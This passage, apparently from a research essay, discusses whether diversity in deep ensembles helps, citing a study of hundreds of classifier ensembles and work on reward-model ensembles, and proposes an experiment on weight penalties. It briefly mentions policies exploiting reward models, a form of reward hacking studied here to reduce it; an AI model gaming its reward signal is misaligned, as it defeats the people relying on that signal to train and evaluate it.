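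Training ensemble members to differ can also make them worse. Abe (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, studied nearly 600 ensembles of neural network classifiers, using methods that trade some of each member's accuracy for more varied predictions. Encouraging variety improved ensembles of low-capacity models but often harmed large networks, and discouraging it was often harmless. One reason is that accurate classifiers can't disagree much without making mistakes. In a comparison of over 1,000 other ensembles, varying the architectures and training methods helped much less than using larger models, even though larger models tended to agree more.

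This is compatible with the results of Eisenstein and colleagues. They made their reward models more varied by changing the pretraining seed, without deliberately sacrificing accuracy, and tested them on responses from policies that were exploiting them. Classifiers evaluated on a fixed test set aren't exploited in this way. A useful test for reward models would be to train ensembles with and without a weight penalty, optimise a policy against each, and collect human ratings of the resulting responses. Those ratings would show whether the penalty had reduced the correlation between the members' errors or had only made their scores less alike.
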